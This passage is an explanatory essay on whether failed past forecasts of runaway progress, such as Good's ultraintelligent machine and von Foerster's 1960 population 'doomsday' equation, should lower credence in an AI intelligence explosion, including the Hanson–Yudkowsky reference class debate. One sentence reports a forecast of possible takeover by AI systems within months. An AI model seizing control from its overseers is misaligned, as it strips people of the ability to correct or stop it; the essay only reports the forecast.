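# Whether past false alarms of runaway progress should lower credence in an AI intelligence explosion

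## What is the argument from past false alarms?

An intelligence explosion is a possible future period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI so effectively that each advance speeds up the next, and progress becomes far faster than before. Some researchers expect one within a few years. People have many times forecast that runaway technological or economic progress would begin by some date, only for the date to pass without it beginning. Such a failed forecast is a false alarm. The sceptical argument from past false alarms is that this record should lower confidence in the present forecast too.

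Most other criticism concerns how an intelligence explosion would work. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts the critics into those who doubt the assumptions about growth, those who point to bottlenecks such as computing power, those who see limits on how far a system can improve itself, and those who object to how people present the risk. A person can argue from false alarms without taking a view on any of this, or even knowing how an AI system works. That explains much of the argument's appeal and is also a reason to examine it carefully.

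### Good's machine and the modern forecast

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to a 1965 article by the British statistician I. J. Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out that this process can repeat, which Good left implicit. Each system builds a successor that is better at AI research than itself. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

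Good argued that if someone builds the machine, the explosion will follow, but he attached no date to this conditional claim. He also thought it "more probable than not" that the machine would be built within the twentieth century, and the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that catalogues dated forecasts about AI, lists that forecast as falsified.

The modern forecast joins three claims:

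- Automation: AI systems will take over the work of AI research.
- Acceleration: this will sharply speed up AI progress.
- Timing: it will happen soon.

A person can accept the automation claim and reject the acceleration claim. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases where AI only speeds up progress by some factor, or where the gains quickly fade. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found the same division among observers. Some take the growing use of AI inside AI companies as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration are coming, while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

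*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets a standard for how sharp progress must be. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises that standard as AI-driven progress so fast that years of advances happen within months. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they argue only that automating AI research could have this effect.

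Predictions about timing have recently become more definite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. It also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, by 2030. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year. The dates in these forecasts have not passed, so nobody can yet count them as right or wrong.

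### An essay due on Monday

A simple example can introduce the terms used in arguments about track records. Suppose a student says on Wednesday that she will finish an essay by Friday night. Her credence in that claim, the probability she assigns to it, is 90 per cent. She reached this figure by working out that she needs an evening to read, a morning to outline and two afternoons to write. Her estimate is an inside view, which means it is based on the details and causes of the case at hand.

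Her flatmate ignores the plan and asks about her last ten essays. She finished two of them on the evening she had predicted and eight later. Those ten essays are the reference class, the past cases to which the flatmate compares the new one. The base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome, so the base rate for finishing on time is 20 per cent. An outside view is an estimate that starts from the base rate.

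The student should probably end up well below 90 per cent, though not necessarily at 20. The eight late essays may all have needed books that other people had borrowed, while this one does not. But she may also have had a good reason for optimism each of those eight times. And the flatmate could have found a different base rate by choosing a different set of essays, such as only the student's history essays or those of everyone in her year.

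### The argument in steps

Carried over to AI, the argument has four premises and a conclusion. The question on which each one turns stands beside it.

1. People have made many dated forecasts of runaway technological or economic progress, and these form a class that one can count. (Are the failures people remember a fair sample?)
2. The forecasts in that class whose dates have passed failed. (What did each forecaster predict, and what did the failure test?)
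3. The forecast of an AI intelligence explosion belongs to the same class. (Which past cases resemble it closely enough?)
4. Nothing sets the AI forecast apart by enough to outweigh the record. (Does it matter that AI would replace the researchers? Is AI already speeding up AI research? Which forecasters of AI progress have been right so far?)
5. So credence in an AI intelligence explosion should fall. (How far?)

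The argument is inductive, so all four premises could be true and the explosion could still happen next year, just as the student might finish on Friday.

Most of the dispute is about whether the AI forecast differs from the earlier false alarms in a way that matters. Forecasters of upheaval nearly always say that this time is different, so a sceptic can fairly discount that claim when no reasons support it. But discounting it does not show that the cases are alike. Settling the question still requires examining the proposed difference, so the outside view is not enough on its own.

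Fisher and Severini (2025) write in *Making AI Inevitable* that anyone who thinks human-level AI is near and will transform society must argue that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. That is a lot to prove, and the description fits writers who extend a long historical curve into the future better than it fits Good, who started from what a capable machine designer could do. His reasoning does not require technology in general to have followed any particular curve.

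### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

The economist Robin Hanson has made the argument from past false alarms for years. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review of a book about robots and unemployment, Hanson (2015) wrote that "many have cried this wolf before". Prominent academics had raised the alarm in the 1960s, and a similar wave in the 1980s led Hanson to leave a graduate course in physics and spend nine years in AI research. The review was about jobs and barely mentioned self-improving AI, but by 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Hanson was applying the same history to fears of an AI explosion. In his account, bursts of anxiety about automation have come roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. Each time, impressive demonstrations led many people to fear, very wrongly, that a rapid explosion would soon automate all human labour.

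The history is evidence, but there is less of it than it first seems. Bursts have come about once every three decades since the 1930s, so there were about three before the present one. Thousands of people may have joined in each, but they were reacting to the same machines and to one another, so they don't count as thousands of separate tests.

Another version of the argument is aimed at the forecasters. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that a job in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator. If so, their forecasts deserve little weight, and anyone who raised their credence because of those forecasts should undo that increase. Credence should drop below its earlier level only if the forecasts are worse than uninformative, so that an expert's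 prediction of an explosion is evidence against one.

The boldest version comes from Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) devotes a section to sixty years "without empirical validation" and counts "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. This version relies on the absence of the event itself, regardless of what anyone forecast. El Louadi adds that self-improvement experiments produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that human researchers devised every major architectural advance of 2023 to 2025. Yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual R&D spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

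The exam figures are weak evidence, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. The observations about who devised what are better evidence, though they stop in November 2025. The larger problem with the sixty years is that for nearly all of that time no machine could do the work of an AI researcher, so the condition in Good's argument was not met. The absence of an explosion is therefore strong evidence against Good's date, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once such a machine existed.

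El Louadi also draws two conclusions of different strength. One passage describes the evidence as refuting the core mechanism, but the paper ends by calling for "a Bayesian update toward skepticism of near-term existential catastrophe", which means lowering one's credence in such a catastrophe because of the evidence. The second conclusion is far easier to defend, but it is about catastrophe, and an intelligence explosion might happen without one.

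The philosopher Dan Williams makes a milder argument, which he calls "default scepticism", about what to expect before looking at the specific evidence. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) argues that crazy things rarely happen and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. On this view, people who expect AI to automate its own research, surpass humans and remake the world within a few years should start from a low probability, because they are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in history. But the essay also cites an assessment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI itself probably accounts for most of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's models, and Williams concedes that he knows of no decisive sceptical argument.

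Williams starts from the base rate of revolutions, while Hanson starts from the record of past forecasts. These can give different probabilities. If people sound the alarm mainly when something unusual is under way, their forecasts will come true more often than a randomly chosen decade brings a revolution. If they sound it whenever a clever gadget appears, a forecast is no reason to think a revolution is more likely than the base rate suggests.

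### Later, smaller or never

A prediction of runaway progress can fail because the progress comes late, is smaller than predicted, or never comes. Sceptics about an intelligence explosion often fail to distinguish between these cases.

People who answer "later" reject only the claim about timing, and missed dates bear most directly on that claim. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions includes a 1958 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The forecast was wrong about the date, but a computer did take the title in 1997. Hanson's own position is largely "later" too. If past trends continue, Hanson expects the world economy to enter a transition some time in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI, and to come out of it doubling every few months or faster, instead of about every fifteen years as it does now. Hanson finds it hard to believe that one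 small AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world combined.

Someone who concludes "smaller or slower" disputes the acceleration claim. Williams thinks the sceptical arguments may at most show that enthusiasts are wrong about the speed and scale of progress, and that even the strongest don't show that they are wrong about its direction. Ord describes one way an explosion could fall short of the most extreme models. Progress might grow faster than any exponential for a time and then slow, because the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes cannot keep shrinking forever. Even so, Ord points out, progress could level off many orders of magnitude above where it started.

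Missed dates support "never" less than any other conclusion. Before anything happens for the first time, every forecast that gave it an earlier date has failed. The sceptic does have some evidence, since the student eventually wrote all the late essays, while no forecast of runaway progress has yet come true even late. But some sceptics in Fisher and Severini's survey of the debate think nobody can make meaningful long-range predictions about technology, and that view supports "never" no better than "soon".

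A hypothetical example shows the effect of confusing when an intelligence explosion might happen with whether it will. Suppose a person gives 80 per cent to AI eventually automating AI research, 50 per cent to a sharp acceleration if it does, and 30 per cent to all this happening within five years if it happens at all. Her credence in an intelligence explosion at some date is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and her credence in one within five years is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent. If she then halves the timing figure to 15 per cent because past predictions missed their dates, her five-year credence drops to 6 per cent, but her credence in an explosion at some date stays at 40 per cent. To lower that, she would need evidence that AI cannot do the research, or that progress would not speed up much if it did.

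## Which forecasts of runaway progress failed, and what did each failure test?

A missed date counts against whatever the forecaster claimed would happen by then, and the forecasters whom sceptics cite made quite different claims. I. J. Good expected a machine that could design its own successor, while the economist John Maynard Keynes, writing in 1930, worried about unemployment. Only some of these forecasters described a feedback loop, in which an output, such as a better machine, helps produce more of itself.

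The table lists nine well-known forecasts. For the AI forecasts, much of the original wording comes from Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the primary texts on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He concluded that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the most famous forecasts.

| Forecast | Date given | Predicted mechanism | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
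| Keynes, 1930 | None | Machines save labour faster than people find new uses for it | Mass unemployment ended |
| Good, 1959 and 1965 | About 1979; later, by 2000 | A machine designs a better machine, which does the same | Nobody built the machine in time |
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960 | November 2026 | More people produce better technology, which supports more people | Growth sped up, then slowed |
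| Simon, 1960 (often dated 1965) | 1980 | Machines become able to do any human work | Nobody built them in time |
| "The Triple Revolution", 1964 | None | Computers and automatic machines make most labour unnecessary | US unemployment fell |
| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation | Researchers largely solve the problem of creating AI | They had not |
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life*, 1970 | 1973 to 1978 | A machine of average intelligence teaches itself to genius level in months | Nobody built it; Minsky denied the quotation |
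| Leontief, 1983 | None | Workers lose their economic role, as farm horses did | Employment kept growing |
| Moravec, 1988 | 2038 | Computing power catches up with the brain | Date not yet reached |

### Machines that nobody built in time

Good gave his first date in a 1959 report, six years before the article that made the idea famous. He guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which puts it between 1972 and 1989. People could then use the machine to design a better one, and the explosion would follow.

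Good wrote in 1962 that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, they could build one that matched a human baby, and for slightly more, one that matched the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

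Good's forecast failed at the lizard step, before the last step, which was the subject of his main claim. In that last step, a machine that understands its own construction improves on it. Nobody was close to having such a machine in 1978, so the forecast's failure didn't test the main claim.

Good kept revising the date. In 1959 he expected the machine in about 20 years. In 1965 he expected it by the end of the century, and in 1970 he put it 24 years away, at around 1994, plus or minus ten years. His record on timing is poor, but he was repeating one line of reasoning, so it would be odd to count his forecasts as four separate failures.

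A sceptic may find this defence of Good too convenient, because no missed date can count against the theory if a forecaster can always reply that nobody had built the machine yet. That is true, and proponents can't cite a passed test either, because the theory has never been tested. The missed dates do count fully against people's ability to judge how close such a machine is, and anyone who expects an intelligence explosion within a few years is relying on that ability.

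Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, raised what looks like the most explicit false alarm. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level within a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Darrach added that other researchers thought this timetable too hopeful and proposed fifteen years instead.

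Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article: Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months collecting rocks, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. None of this shows what Minsky believed in 1970. He later remembered agreeing with a colleague that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that view dates from 1981. Sceptics would do better to cite Minsky's published 1967 prediction that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. He was wrong, but he was predicting what machines would be able to do, and the passage describes no feedback loop.

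Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the remark to 1965, when it appeared in a collection of his essays, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to still do much of this work, keeping their advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and dealing with others face to face. His forecast about capability had failed by 1980, but he made no claim about machines improving machines.

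Most specialists did not share these short timetables, at least by the early 1970s. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50.

The roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast is still open, so it does not yet count as a failure. He extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match his estimate of the brain's, and in the 1988 book *Mind Children* he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038. The writer Vernor Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence is also open, until 2030.

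### Alarms about jobs

Hanson is right that people worried about automation in the 1930s, 1960s and 1980s. But the fears they expressed at the time were usually milder than the fear of a rapid explosion that Hanson attributes to them.

Keynes's 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" popularised the phrase "technological unemployment", by which he meant that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they were finding new uses for it. But he called this a temporary phase, and he predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. That requires steady growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year, which is far too slow to count as an explosion.

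"The Triple Revolution", a memorandum that a group of academics and activists sent to President Lyndon Johnson in 1964, comes closest to fitting Hanson's account. It argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines would make almost unlimited production possible with less and less human labour, and it called on the government to guarantee everyone an income. US unemployment then fell from about 5 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969. Even this forecast, though, was about machines making goods, not about machines designing better machines at an ever faster rate.

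In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that tractors had driven off farms. Computing's excitement then was about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The computer maker DEC used one to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser considers the evidence mixed, but judges that the boom was mainly about useful narrow programs. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three published predictions of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992. All three were based on trends in computing power, and two were Moravec's. Senior AI researchers were meanwhile trying to calm the excitement. At a 1984 panel they coined the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared would follow if expectations rose too high.

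Hanson left physics for AI in that decade, so he may have heard bolder claims in conversation than people put into print. But a sceptic can treat the three bursts as failed forecasts of an explosion only if somebody forecast one, and in print the job alarms were about employment. The failure of those alarms is a reason to doubt that the next clever machine will put everyone out of work.

### The population equation

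The feedback loop in the population forecast was already running when the forecasters wrote. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published the forecast in *Science* in November 1960 as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". According to MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), the article became something of a sensation, and newspapers and magazines around the world discussed it.

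Biologists often assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so each extra fly lowers the growth rate and the population levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that people differ because they can communicate. They argued that a larger human population can cooperate and invent more, which improves living conditions and raises the growth rate.

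They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958, and found that this formula fitted them well:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year, so the bracket is the number of years left until "doomsday". The exponent, 0.99, is so close to 1 that the formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the years left. Whenever the time left halves, the population about doubles.

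Under the 1960 formula, each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before. With 67 years left before the end of 2026, the next doubling takes about 33 years, and the ones after that take about 17, 8 and 4. These intervals never add up to more than 67 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in by then. A population growing exponentially at 2 per cent a year instead doubles about every 35 years, so it becomes enormous but is finite at every date. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the 1960 formula, population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

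Some calculus gives the same result. If the growth rate per person is proportional to the population, then

dN/dt = aN²

where a is a constant. Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year. A quantity that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. As Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* explains, one generally appears whenever the growth rate rises as a power of the population, so the rise need not be exactly proportional.

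The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner showed that the calculation needs little data. In 1972 the population N was 3.73 billion, and a was about 5 × 10⁻¹² per person per year. The time left is 1/(aN), or about 54 years, which gives a date of 2026.

### How long the fit held

Putting years into the full formula gives the middle column below. The last column is the actual population, rounded.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
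| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

This forecast held up well for thirty years. The formula's population figure was about 7 per cent too low in 1960 and about 5 per cent too low in 1990. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. By 2020 the formula gave more than three times the actual population.

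Later writers disagree about when growth stopped following the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the change to the 1960s, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the gap became evident from the late 1970s. The historian MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve began to lose accuracy only around 1993 (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026).

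Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate the growth rate from the total population. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years left, which is 1.5 per cent in 1960, 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 2.7 per cent in 1990. The actual rate peaked at about 2.1 per cent in the late 1960s, fell below the required rate around the mid-1970s, and was under 2 per cent in 1990. But the population had been larger than the formula predicted, so slower growth took many years to bring it below the prediction. The mechanism had therefore failed about two decades before the failure was visible in the total. A close fit to a long curve is thus weaker evidence than it seems that the process behind the curve is still working.

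### The margin and the birthday

The exact date in the title, Friday, 13 November, is a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The paper itself gives the date of the singularity a margin of error of plus or minus five and a half years.

The forecast fails even though its stated range, 2021 to 2032, has not yet ended. With doomsday moved to the latest date in that range and the rest of the formula unchanged, there should have been about 33 billion people in November 2026. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, puts the actual number at around 8.3 billion.

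The narrow margin came from assuming that one law had governed the whole two thousand years. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the population evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) refitted the curve with newer data, found that this kind of growth began only around 1700, and attributed it to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Before that, population followed a slower curve that pointed to a singularity in 3130. Someone extrapolating in 1690 would therefore have predicted a date about 1,100 years later than the 2030 implied by data from 1700 to 2000. The 2030 forecast would also have been wrong, because growth slowed.

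Yakovenko's new curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. The world's population may already be higher than that, although part of the difference arises because Yakovenko fitted the curve to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than those of the United Nations.

### Why the loop broke

The loop required more people to produce better technology, and that technology to produce more people. The first part held up well. DeGeurin notes that von Foerster was right to expect human ingenuity to keep the world mostly fed, which many people in 1960 doubted.

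The second half failed. Better medicine and more food had long added to the population, because fewer people died while families stayed large. Then people in one country after another began to have fewer children, even as they grew richer and healthier. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk. In Gibbs, Cohen says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

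The loop broke in the 1970s, when there were only about 4 billion people, because one of its links depended on parents' choices, which the equation had no term for. Sceptics often say that runaway growth must stop because the world is finite. They are right, but lack of room did not stop it in this case. Proponents have to admit that a loop can appear to work for centuries and still depend on a link that nobody has thought to examine.

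### Did the authors mean it?

*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues, roughly, that von Foerster's paper was a joke throughout and so can't fairly be counted as a failed forecast. Rocha discussed the paper with von Foerster and reports that the model was a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. Von Foerster's paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. By the paper's calculation, this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. People later cut it by roughly that much without any central control.

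MacEachern also doubts that the authors expected humanity to end on that day. In their subtitle, the population becomes infinite on that date only if the growth of the previous two thousand years continues.

There is also evidence that the authors meant the work seriously. When critics wrote to *Science* to call it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", the authors replied more than once, defending both the mathematics and the conclusions. They titled one reply "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", which suggests that they cared about the difference. The paper also makes a claim that is neither conditional nor obviously a joke. It concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, as it had for over 100.

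"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" is best read as serious about its equation and the feedback behind it, but joking about the infinite population and the exact date. On that reading, it was right that technology would keep up, but its equation failed because population growth did not keep accelerating as the equation required. That counts as a failed forecast even if the infinite population was never meant literally.

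### How many of the misses concern the explosion itself

Of the nine forecasts, only the population one failed after a self-accelerating loop had been running, so it is the only failure that gives evidence about whether such loops keep going. That evidence is only an analogy, because the loop consisted of people and their inventions. Four other forecasts give evidence about timing. Good's forecasts and the *Life* quotation describe an intelligence explosion that would follow once a certain machine was built, but nobody built it in time. Simon, and Minsky in 1967, expected very capable machines too early. The three alarms about jobs give no evidence on either question, and Moravec's date is still twelve years away.

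These failures give little support to the claim that an intelligence explosion will never happen. They give more support to doubts that it will happen soon, because all four forecasts were too early. Researchers who knew the field as well as anyone thought that machines with human abilities were a few decades away at most.

The population case gives some support to each side. World population growth did feed on itself for about three centuries, so nobody can reject an intelligence explosion on the ground that such growth is impossible. But this self-reinforcing growth ended long before it reached any physical limit. One case cannot show how often feedback loops end that way, so sceptics need more cases in which a loop ran if they want to use the record as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

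## Which past cases should an AI intelligence explosion be compared with?

A sceptic who wants more past cases than the population equation has to decide what kind of event an intelligence explosion would be. It would be an invention, a jump in economic growth, a prophecy come true and the arrival of a new kind of intelligence. Each description puts it in a different reference class with a different base rate, and the past data do not show which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

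The student with the essay due on Monday has the same problem. Two of her last ten essays were on time, which gave a base rate of 20 per cent. Suppose the new essay is about history, and so were three of the ten, including both that were on time. The base rate for her history essays is then 67 per cent. Another candidate is the rate for all the essays in her year, say 45 per cent. Each figure is a correct count, so counting more carefully won't show which one to use. The history essays resemble the new one most, but there are only three of them.

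Base rates help when similar-looking cases also share the hidden causes of their outcomes, but they are a poor guide to the next case when the cases share only a label. A student's flatmate can predict that the next essay will be late without knowing why, as long as whatever delayed the last ten is still at work.

### An event unlike any other

In October 2005 Hanson argued about this on a mailing list with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky thought no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to support an outside view. Hanson suggested comparing AI's arrival with every event that someone had predicted and called "so different from existing events that nothing else was similar to it". Researchers could find out what fraction of these predictions came true and how long they took, then use regression to adjust for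 other features of each prediction.

If Hanson's class were used, a forecaster could not exempt a forecast from it by insisting that nothing like the predicted event has ever happened, because that claim would be a reason to include the forecast.

Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that Hanson had made up the reference class with a good idea of what the data would show, and could just as well have used predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He argued that no ready-made list of cases existed, so whoever compiled one would have to judge what to include, and would more easily remember the cases that supported their thesis. He reserved the term "outside view" for questions where one can look up a paper, or ask an expert, and learn what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing.

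Hanson could answer the worry about memory by writing down the rules for inclusion and asking someone with no stake in the result to apply them. He would find it harder to answer the worry that the class groups forecasts by how people talk about them. Such a class would include both the physicists who warned in 1939 of a new type of bomb and every preacher who has said the world was about to end.

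### Reference class tennis

The argument resumed in 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning. A writer called taw classed the singularity, a term Yudkowsky uses for the intelligence explosion, among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". Taw said such beliefs had come true 0 per cent of the time.

Some readers objected that the Industrial Revolution had brought a new world. Both they and taw could be right, because taw was counting beliefs that a new world was coming, not the times one came. The world may change completely from time to time even if the people who announce such changes are nearly always wrong.

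Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's reference class with a different one. Hanson compared the singularity to earlier jumps in economic growth. Yudkowsky, if forced to choose, would compare it to the origin of life and to the moment when human designers began to do what only evolution had done before. His class suggests that people who expect things to carry on roughly as before will end up looking absurdly cautious. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class.

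Yudkowsky's reference class has two members, both enormous changes, and leaves out every change that looked enormous but was not. It is as open as anything Hanson proposed in 2005 to the charge of having been made up with an answer in mind. Yudkowsky in effect conceded this by preferring to give up analogies and reason about causes instead.

Yudkowsky also examined why people trust outside views. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a day expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days early but finished one day early, as they said they usually had in the past. Yudkowsky compared such cases to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls, because the new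 case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. Self-improving AI differs from the invention of farming, or from the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel, far more than one student's essay differs from the next. So the experiments give no special reason to trust a forecast about AI that starts from farming or from Daniel.

Hanson replied in the comments that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. An outside view uses categories based on surface features, which people have found useful in many settings, while an inside view uses categories about hidden workings and needs longer chains of inference. Hanson asked how well other people had done when they reasoned with Yudkowsky's categories, "intelligence" and "self-improving". He also denied having tried to end the discussion, and Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually didn't.

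Yudkowsky was right that nobody has tested outside views on events this unusual. But nobody has tested causal reasoning on them either, so Hanson's request for a track record still stands. Yudkowsky thought that such reasoning could support only weak and vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself explosively. A prediction like that has no deadline to miss, so it can never provide that track record.

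### Should people stop saying "outside view"?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once urged people to use the outside view much more, but later proposed dropping the term. Kokotajlo had noticed people using it for reference classes, but also for extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo listed one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive among both the things people call outside views and the things they call inside views.

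Kokotajlo's main complaint was that the experiments support counting similar cases, but people claim the same support for a hunch. Kokotajlo estimated that only about a fifth of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class at all. Someone who says that an intelligence explosion is unlikely "on the outside view" may have counted failed forecasts, may be trusting expert opinion, or may just find the idea weird, and each of these reasons needs a different reply.

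The best defence of the term "outside view" is that people might reason worse without it. One commenter told Kokotajlo that the average intellectual still pays too little attention to past cases, and that someone who gives up a bad outside view may well replace it with a worse inside view. The commenter also thought that speakers usually make clear which trend or class they have in mind, and favoured the smaller change of saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". That seems the better remedy, because it keeps the habit of looking at past cases without implying that there is only one set to look at.

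### Four rival classes

The reference classes proposed for an intelligence explosion lead to very different expectations. The table's growth figures come from Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, and its figures for inventions and species come from Freitas-Groff (2023), *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a collection of reference classes for the dangers of superhuman AI.

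| Class | Typical members | What it implies for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed prophecies | Predicted new worlds and technological catastrophes | Almost no chance of upheaval |
| Jumps in economic growth | The starts of farming and industry | A further jump, after which the economy doubles in anything from about a week to four years |
| Major inventions | Writing, the technologies of the Industrial Revolution | A 1.3 to 17.8 per cent chance of transforming the world within 50 years |
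| Newly intelligent species | Humans, great apes, other primates | Between 0 and 67 per cent of other species die out |

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) compares predictions about AI with earlier prophecies of catastrophe. It describes how people since the First World War have expected air war, nuclear weapons, overpopulation, pollution and global warming to destroy civilisation, and how many now expect the same of AI. The article acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the pattern.

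This class is a poor comparison for an intelligence explosion because most of its members are predictions of destruction, and few involve progress that speeds itself up. Some of the predictions also failed partly because people acted on them, as when most wealthy countries made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s. When people avert a disaster, the fact that it didn't happen is not evidence that the danger was imaginary.

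### The economy's earlier jumps

Hanson's class of growth jumps deserves more attention than the others because it consists of events in which progress really did become far faster. The paper starts from 54 estimates of world product (the total value of what people produce) spanning about two million years. Hanson's simplest model treats the economy as a sum of parts, each growing exponentially at its own rate. A fast-growing part may start too small to notice, but it eventually outgrows everything else, and the whole economy then grows at that part's rate.

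| Part of the economy | Doubling time | When it became the largest part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| (no clear interpretation) | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The part with the 58-year doubling time seems to be there only because a plain sum makes the Industrial Revolution too abrupt. Hanson's preferred model does without it. If x is the output of the old economy and y that of the new one, the model combines them as

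(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

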